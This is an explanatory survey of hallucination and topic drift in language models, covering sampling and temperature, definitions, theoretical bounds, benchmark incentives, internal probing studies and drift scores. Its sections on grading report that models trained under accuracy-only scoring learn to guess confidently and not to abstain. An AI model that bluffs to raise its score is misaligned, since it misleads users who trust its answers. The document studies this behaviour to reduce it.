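# Hallucination and topic drift in language models: causes, measurement and whether decoding-time control reduces them

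## How language models write text, and what counts as hallucination or topic drift

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It can answer questions, summarise documents and draft prose, usually in fluent sentences, but those sentences may be false or off topic. Researchers use the term hallucination when a model presents a falsehood as fact or adds something to a summary that the document does not support, and topic drift when the text wanders from the subject set by the prompt. Developers can try to reduce both problems by training the model further, or they can use decoding-time control, which leaves the trained model unchanged and alters how its predictions are turned into words.

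### From scores to words

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure turns the scores into probabilities, takes one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product with one factor per token:

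P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything to its left. A badly chosen token therefore becomes part of the context for all the tokens after it.

The step from logits to probabilities uses a function named the softmax. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a positive number, the temperature, then

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the third column of the table.

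| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 73.1% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Canberra", and is the usual baseline in experiments. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature T = 1 about one run in three would name the wrong city. Lowering the temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it above 1 spreads probability more evenly.

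Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from that set. With p = 0.9, "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 91%, so "Melbourne" is excluded. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling because no fixed number suits every context, as there may be hundreds of reasonable continuations or only one or two.

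The tail matters because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that even absurd continuations therefore keep some probability, and sampling from the full distribution can produce text unrelated to its subject. Holtzman and colleagues showed both repetition and drift by giving GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with high overall probability, repeated the name of a Mexican university. Unrestricted sampling drifted to "Bolivian Cavalleros". Their result doesn't describe current models, but the trade-off between repetition and randomness still explains why decoding settings exist.

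None of these steps checks whether the answer is true. If the model had scored "Sydney" at 2 and "Canberra" at 1, greedy decoding would choose "Sydney" every time, and lowering the temperature would make sampling choose it more often.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The logits come from training, which happens in stages. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and its developers adjust its weights (the stored numbers that determine how it computes) until the predictions improve. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well add a second quiz question, because lists of questions are common in its training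 text.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. A model that has had this later training is called instruction-tuned.

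Experimental results from base models may not fully generalize to instruction-tuned models. Base models have much room to improve at following requests, so a control method that helps them do this may help an instruction-tuned model less. The reward models that guide training can also guide a finished model's choice of words.

### Hallucination and its two kinds

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the given source does not support. The definition covers both cases because the term's meaning has widened over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers first used it for translations disconnected from the source text. Work on summarisation extended it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. When people began asking models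 questions without supplying a document, the term came to include false statements as well. Recent surveys keep both senses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, much as Huang and colleagues do.

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the facts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. A factual error can also be entirely made up, as in their example of a "Parisian tiger" that supposedly went extinct because the Eiffel Tower was built.

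A statement is unfaithful if the supplied document or context does not support it, whether or not it is true. Huang and colleagues give the example of a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a summary that contradicts it by placing the source in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". A summary that correctly added the river's length would also be unfaithful if the passage never mentioned it.

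Either kind of hallucination can occur without the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so a researcher in summarisation would count it as a hallucination and a researcher in question answering would not. If a document contains a mistake and the model repeats it, the statement is faithful to the document but factually wrong.

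Liu and colleagues propose that, to settle such cases, an evaluation should name a reference world (a document, a database or the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. This rule is narrower than common practice in summarisation, because a claim that the reference leaves open counts as unknown and not as a hallucination. Disclosing these choices is useful because a reported drop in hallucinations doesn't otherwise show whether unfaithful statements or factual errors fell. A method that ties a model more closely to its context can reduce unfaithful statements without reducing factual errors, and can even add factual errors if the context is wrong.

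The definition also requires that the error be "presented as fact". A model that answers "I don't know" has abstained, and one that answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps Sydney" has expressed doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that neither response is a hallucination, since both warn the reader to check. They audited 91 papers on hallucination in text and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that research should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The distinction affects measurement because a model that refuses every question never hallucinates. A fall in hallucinations therefore means little unless we also know how many questions the model still answered.

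Some critics object to the word "hallucination", partly because it suggests that a program perceives things. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation", and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to false content presented confidently. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this term carries less stigma for people with mental illness. Some philosophers favour "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth, but "hallucination" remains the common term in research.

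### Topic drift

Topic drift occurs when generated text moves away from the subject set by the prompt, whether or not the text is true. For example, each of the four sentences below could appear in a reply to the prompt "Explain how honeybees make honey."

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **On topic** | Worker bees collect nectar and fan it with their wings to dry it. | Worker bees make honey from pollen and build the comb out of nectar. |
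| **Off topic** | The bee is an emblem of Manchester, whose railway to Liverpool opened in 1830. | The bee is an emblem of Manchester, whose railway to Liverpool opened in 1730. |

A fact-checker would pass the left column and fail the right, while someone checking relevance would pass the top row and fail the bottom, whether or not the date of the railway is correct. A method could therefore fix one failure without affecting the other, since text that stays on the topic of honeybees can still be wrong about them throughout.

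Drift in real model output often follows associations like the one from bees to Manchester. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) reports a model that was given the opening "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the". The model continued with "ground" and then described Batman, "a fictional superhero created by Bob Kane and Bill Finger". That description is true, but the paper says its test prompts were designed to trigger "hallucinations", which shows how easily drift and hallucination are confused.

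Definitions of drift vary too. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) defines it as the shift in content between the beginning and the end of a text. By that definition, a reply to a question about bees has drifted if it starts with bees and ends with railways, but not if it is about railways throughout. The definition used here counts both as drift.

Other definitions combine hallucination and topic drift. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic drift" for text that leaves the subject of its prompt and loses relevance, coherence or truthfulness as it goes on. NIST's "confabulation" also covers both output that diverges from the prompt and output that contradicts itself. A joint term is suitable for judging whether a text has gone bad, but poorly suited to finding out what a remedy changed. In one scoring example from Spataru and colleagues, a biography of the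 rapper Iggy Azalea mentions that Mariah Carey is a singer, and this true statement is marked "False" because it is irrelevant. A method that removed such asides would raise the factual accuracy score without correcting any false statements.

Coherence is how well a text holds together and fits its prompt, and studies measure it in different ways. It needs to be treated separately from accuracy and staying on topic. A consistent story about a country that does not exist is coherent but false. Accurate facts about the right subject may still read poorly if they are in random order.

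### Decoding-time control

Decoding-time control is any change to token choice or internal activations during generation that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between the input text and the logits. The definition excludes rewriting the prompt, because that changes the input, and correcting a text after the model has finished it. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates methods that act before, during and after decoding.

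The most direct way to control decoding is to change the next-token probabilities. In the earlier example, the model wrongly scores "Sydney" at 2, "Canberra" at 1 and "Melbourne" at 0. If an outside signal favours "Canberra" by one point, the control method multiplies that signal by a strength λ and adds it to the logits. At λ = 0.5, "Canberra" rises from 24.5% to 34.8%, still behind "Sydney". At λ = 2, it reaches 70.5% and greedy decoding picks it. The same arithmetic would raise "Melbourne" if the signal favoured it, so the result depends on where the signal comes from. Researchers have taken it from a second language model, from a reward model and from the model's own earlier computations.

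Control can also act on longer stretches of text. The model produces several complete or partial candidates, and a scorer picks one to keep. Some authors put this in a separate category. *REAR* (2026), for example, reserves "decoding-time" for methods that alter the next-token distribution, and contrasts them with its own, which ranks whole or partial responses. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that sampling-based methods depend on the base model's ability to produce good candidates. For example, if eight drafts all contain the same error, choosing the best one does not remove it.

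The remaining place to intervene is inside the network, where a method can add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations at some layer and so change the logits. Pan and colleagues describe many such methods, most of them built to make models safer or closer to human preferences. Much reward-guided decoding was developed for the same purposes. Success at those aims doesn't show that the output is more truthful or relevant, which has to be measured separately.

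Control during decoding is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Retraining a large model takes data, computing power and time, and Pan and colleagues warn that it can overwrite knowledge the model already had. Control during decoding avoids retraining, and a user can adjust its strength or switch it off. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) cites a method called decoding-time realignment, which imitates models trained toward human preferences to different degrees, without a new training run for each. However, the user often needs access to logits or activations, which companies that sell a model only as an online service may not provide. Methods that generate several candidates also need computing time for each one.

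Kim and colleagues offer a way to test how much a change in decoding could achieve even in principle. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five decoding settings, but without adding hints. If any attempt produced the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge, and they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt failed and no answer expressed doubt, they call the error a "confabulation", a narrower use of the word than NIST's. They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The boundary between the two is not fixed, since one more paraphrase may always produce the right answer. But where the model has no access to a fact,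 reweighting its own predictions is unlikely to supply it, and any correction has to come from a control signal that contains the missing information.

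## Why language models state falsehoods

A model's access to a fact depends first on its training text. Later training influences whether the model answers or abstains when it lacks the fact. Even when a model has learned a fact, it can generate a wrong token while answering, and that error can lead to others later in the reply.

### Pre-training

Language models repeat some falsehoods from their training text, which contains mistakes, outdated statements and conspiracy theories. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true.

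Their argument is that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The share of falsehoods in the text that the model generates then obeys

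generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above the threshold and their total probability in the source. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if it rains on as many days as the forecasts imply.

When the statements are answers to questions, V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test statements and δ is 2%, at least about 17.5% of its answers are false.

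The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. A false statement rated above the threshold has probability 1/(2E) in the test, and the model generates it with probability greater than 1/E, which is more than twice as much. The other mistake is a true statement rated below the threshold. If δ is small, the model gives low-rated statements about as much total probability as they have in the source. Only a little of that can go to true statements, since there are V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

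The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If the total probability the model gave to its high-rated statements were too high or too low, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would tend to find that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

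The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from patterns. Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements. Five give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is 20%. An estimator that originated with Alan Turing uses this rate as the probability that the next statement from the same source is about someone new. A base model that imitates the source will therefore give dates for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

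The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person, but it would then no longer match the source, which gives dates for such people. In this example, δ would rise to about 20% and the lower bound would fall to zero.

Ten statements are too few for the theorem itself, which holds with 99% probability and subtracts a correction for sample size:

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

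N is the number of training examples. At a singleton rate of 20%, the bound for birthdays before subtracting δ is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. With ten thousand, it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that people ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the right answers are random and independent of one another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the first three assumptions fail. There may be fewer errors where the last one fails, because many real facts are partly predictable. For instance, a person's name gives some evidence about where they were born.

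Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a slope below one. They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies and again found more hallucination when more facts appeared only once.

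Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. T5-Small's hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, with no loss of accuracy on prompted questions. Both GPT-2 models hallucinated more after the same late repetition, but improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, but they didn't measure how often a large assistant hallucinates. Two of the people who proved the theorem also reviewed the paper, so the check is not entirely independent.

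*PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that appeared less often in their training text. It also reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

Some falsehoods have causes other than rarity. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials its answers were "2" or "3". The model receives the word as a few tokens, so individual letters are hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly answered "1". Models also learn associations in one direction. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this "reversal curse", in which a model that can complete a fact in the order it appeared in training may fail when a question reverses that order.

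### Post-training and grading

Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained errors.

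The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the theorem and gives more weight to grading. It adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

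When the prompt stated that only correct answers would score and that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its wrong answers rose by 56 points to 76.7%.

The *Nature* version also tests a simple remedy on four models that were at the frontier in February 2026, when the experiment ran. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly and wrongly. The shares of wrong answers are approximate and derived from the published scores.

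| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the prompts stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the check raised all four models' scores.

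Training experiments confirm that rewards change how often a model abstains. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward that treats abstentions and errors alike drove abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that scores abstentions below correct answers but above wrong ones preserved it. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of the second kind can make a model abstain so much early in training that it stops learning.

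*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that rarely abstained, with full reward for a correct answer or stated uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It gave far fewer wrong answers, but because it answered fewer than half the questions, its correct answers also fell somewhat, to about 18% of all responses.

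These results show that incentives can cause guessing, but not how much of existing assistants' guessing comes from developers' attention to benchmark scores. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when a continuation lacks support in the world. Rewards may change how often it produces the words "I don't know", but on their view it has no way to determine when those words are appropriate. They support this argument with tests of a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when the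 check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in these tests.

Kalai and colleagues had already answered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem that errors are unavoidable applies only to calibrated models, and later training can break calibration. The success of an external checker fits both accounts, since a checker with the right facts would help whatever caused the errors. The two sides disagree about whether a model contains a usable signal of its own ignorance. The trained Qwen model suggests that it does, at least in part, because its accuracy on the questions it still answered nearly doubled, which would not have happened if it had abstained at random.

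### Answers held inside the model

Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' probabilities and activations. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model of Classical Chinese on real and fabricated historical events. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for the fabricated events. But the model used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on those it could not, because such phrases are a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

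When a model's activations show that it is familiar with a subject, its answer is not necessarily true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston and completes "was born in the city of" with "Portland". Errors like this arise through a different internal process from correct answers, so a detector that reads the activations can often identify them. Other errors draw on real associations with the subject, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A detector has more trouble with these because they look much like correct recall inside the model.

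How often a model makes up an answer also depends on the type of question. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four instruction-tuned models about invented people and things, using 15 relations such as the instrument that a musician plays. A relation is linear if a single simple mathematical map takes the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer and the less often they refused, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This may be because such a map returns a plausible answer for any subject, even an invented one.

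In other cases, the model gives a wrong answer even though the correct one is detectable inside it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied this with 500 PopQA questions and eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ruscio and Thompson looked only at the first token of the answer. For each failure, they checked whether activations in the middle layers favoured the correct token over up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

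The logit lens, which applies the model's own final calculation to these earlier activations, found the correct token ahead in 23–42% of failures. A separately trained probe found it ahead in 27–31%. The second figure is easier to interpret because Ruscio and Thompson also trained the same probe on random labels, and this control still succeeded in 10–15% of cases. The methods also differed in which failures they identified as containing the answer, and three methods all found it in only 10–16% of cases. The results therefore support the claim that some failures contain a readable correct answer that the model doesn't output, but they don't establish how common this is.

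Ruscio and Thompson then changed the activations just before the final scores, raising the correct token's support to the level typical of the model's successful answers. The correct token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. The full answer was correct in only 30–38% of these cases. A model can produce the first token of a name and still get the rest wrong, particularly when several names begin alike. The intervention requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it tests the mechanism but is not a method users could apply.

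Penalising common words would probably correct few of these errors. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average preferences across questions already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and these preferences correlated with how common a token is. But removing the pattern of activations associated with frequency recovered the right token in only 2–5% of failures.

Wording made a much larger difference. The same model could succeed with one format of a question and fail with another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied late-layer activations from the successful format into the failing one, they recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Activations from a different question recovered it in at most 12%. These figures come from only 18 to 45 pairs per model. The results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing a question can bring out an answer the model at first failed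 to give.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong token can also lead to further errors. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may naturally go on to explain why, and that explanation will probably be false too. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so lack of knowledge can't explain the mistakes they recognised.

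Those models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used web searches to check each claim in long answers from open models in the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. In Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

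The 8-billion-parameter model made far fewer unsupported claims than the smallest model, although Chakrabarti concludes from the ratios that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model's errors clustered more, so a first error was a stronger warning that the next claim would also be unsupported.

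Errors could cluster without one causing another, because neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure matter. Chakrabarti therefore intervened during generation. A stronger model assessed each possible next token, and where it disagreed sharply with the model writing the answer, the method lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement (KL divergence) the same. With the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%, and the length of that text hardly changed. Applying the change only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors.

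This is good evidence that changing the decoding can interrupt a run of errors, but it shows less clearly that the weaker model could have done so alone. Even with the average held fixed, the method uses the stronger model's probability for every candidate token, and those probabilities may reflect facts that the weaker model lacks.

In the same experiments, uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell halfway back within one token. Disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall as far. A common warning signal, based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, was also 28–34% weaker for follow-up errors than for the first one. Methods that act only when a model is uncertain are therefore less likely to work after the first mistake.

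### What decoding could reach

Decoding alone can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so how far it could correct falsehoods depends on their cause. For some causes, the most it can do without outside help is make the model decline to answer.

| Cause | Does the model hold the right information? | What decoding could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was absent from training, or too rare to learn | No | Abstain, or add the fact from an outside signal |
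| The training text repeats a falsehood | Sometimes, if the true version also appears there | Favour the true version, given a signal that separates them |
| The model represents the problem poorly, as in counting letters | Partly | Little in a single step; intermediate steps may help |
| Training rewards guessing | Varies by question | Abstain when the model's answers disagree |
| The right answer scores below a wrong one | Yes | Raise its score or pick it from several attempts |
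| An early error leads to others | Often | Avoid the first error, or go back and replace it |

The share of errors that decoding could correct may be larger in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated facts that a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall directly. Frontier models had stored nearly all the facts, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that it could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. Like decoding-time control, written reasoning works without retraining, though it adds intermediate text and need not change how the model picks its tokens.

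Ruscio and Thompson could make the correct token more likely because they already knew the correct answers. A practical decoding method does not have those answers, so it needs another signal that tends to favour true answers over plausible false ones. Agreement between repeated attempts is only a partial substitute, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Even with that check, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 9% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

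## Why generated text wanders from its subject

One simple explanation of topic drift is that the model draws an odd token by chance and continues from there. *Projected Autoregression* points out that in standard decoding each token is final, so the model cannot go back and replace it. An irrelevant remark can then lead to more irrelevant remarks, much as a false claim can lead to more false claims.

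### Unlucky tokens and recovery

Suppose every token had an independent 1% chance of leading off topic. A 256-token text would then stay on topic throughout with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 7.6%. If more careful sampling cut the risk to 0.1% per token, that probability would rise to 77%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes a version of this argument, about errors in general, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others. On that view, models that write one token at a time inevitably fail on long outputs.

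The calculation gives the chance that a text never leaves its subject, but a text that leaves can also come back. If d is the chance per token of leaving the topic and r is the chance per token of returning, the share of tokens on topic approaches r / (r + d) as the text gets longer. With d at 1%, that share is 83% if r is 5%, but only 9% if r is 0.1%.

Some evidence suggests that language models can recover from their own mistakes while generating text. In training, a model learns from text written by people, but when it generates, it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers expected this mismatch, known as exposure bias, to make long texts steadily worse. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch caused some loss of quality, but that the loss did not grow as the preceding text became longer. The study tested early models and looked at general quality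 and consistency, not specifically at whether the text stayed on topic.

One error can also make later errors more likely, so errors are not always independent. Once a reply about honeybees has mentioned Manchester, the city is part of the context, and a sentence about its railways becomes more likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect correlated errors. The network processes every token with the same fixed matrices, so similar inaccuracies can recur.

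Tokens also differ in how much damage they can do. Most of them finish a word or a phrase and have little chance of changing the subject. *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore separates a small number of key tokens from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. If only 20 of the 256 tokens had the 1% risk and the others had none, the text would stay on topic 82% of the time. The estimate depends on the assumption that key tokens are rare and make up a smaller share of longer texts.

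The effect of an error also depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models how strongly each position in a text depends on earlier ones. It assumes that this dependence is mostly local in code, so an error affects the text near it. It assumes that every part of a poem depends on every other, so one early error can spoil the whole poem.

### The drift score

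Spataru and colleagues tried to measure whether real texts deteriorate in this way. They had Llama 2 70B, a base model Meta released in 2023, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The instruction-tuned version of the same model then split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Supported facts received the label 1 and all others 0.

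Their drift score looks for the point that best separates correct facts from incorrect ones. For a text with N facts, a split after fact k has the value

score(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts labelled 1 + share of the other N − k facts labelled 0)

The drift score is the highest value among all splits that leave at least m facts on each side, and the split with that value is the drift point. Suppose a text has the labels 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 and m is 2.

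| Split after fact | Supported before the split | Unsupported after the split | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | **0.90** |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 |

The best split comes after the third fact, so the drift score is 0.9. A text whose correct facts all came before its incorrect ones would score 1.

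Choosing the best split inflates the drift score even when the order is random. Spataru and colleagues expected a score of around 0.5 for a text with no clear order, but the 70 possible orders of the eight labels above average 0.65. Eight of the 70, or 11%, score at least 0.9, so a high score from a short text is weak evidence of drift.

The Llama 2 70B biographies that mixed correct and incorrect facts contained about 47 facts on average. The average drift score over all 500 biographies was 0.78, and other models scored about the same.

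| Model | Facts supported | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4% | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.6% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 0.78 |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the order of right and wrong facts hardly changed. In 37% of the Llama 2 70B biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% gave ten correct facts before the first wrong one.

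Biographies can average 0.78 without being mostly right up to some point and mostly wrong after it. About 55% of the facts in these biographies were unsupported. If a text opens with one or two correct facts and 55% of the rest are wrong, a split after the opening already scores about 0.78. Biographies tend to open with easy facts, such as a person's occupation. To limit this effect, Spataru and colleagues repeated the analysis with at least three facts on each side of the split, and 44.9% of the biographies still scored above 0.75.

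They also ran a permutation test on the biographies that scored 0.75 or more, shuffling the labels of each text 1,000 times and counting how often a shuffled version scored as high as the original. The paper's main text gives an average probability below 0.02, while an appendix gives the figure as less than 0.02% of shuffles. Either figure makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of these texts, and the researchers concluded that somewhat over 40% of the biographies drifted significantly. They didn't test the lower-scoring texts, so the overall average score of 0.78 doesn't show that a typical biography drifts.

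The examples suggest that "drift" here mostly means a loss of accuracy. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand fell into a loop of false claims that she was a former Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. A biography of the rugby player Steve Cummins contained a correct fact followed by an invented career. A biography of the actor Matthew Perry was accurate for several sentences, followed by the false claim that he studied at the University of Southern California, where he had only intended to enrol. All three texts stayed on their subject. The label 0 covers both irrelevant and false facts, so the score can't show how much of the decline was topic drift.

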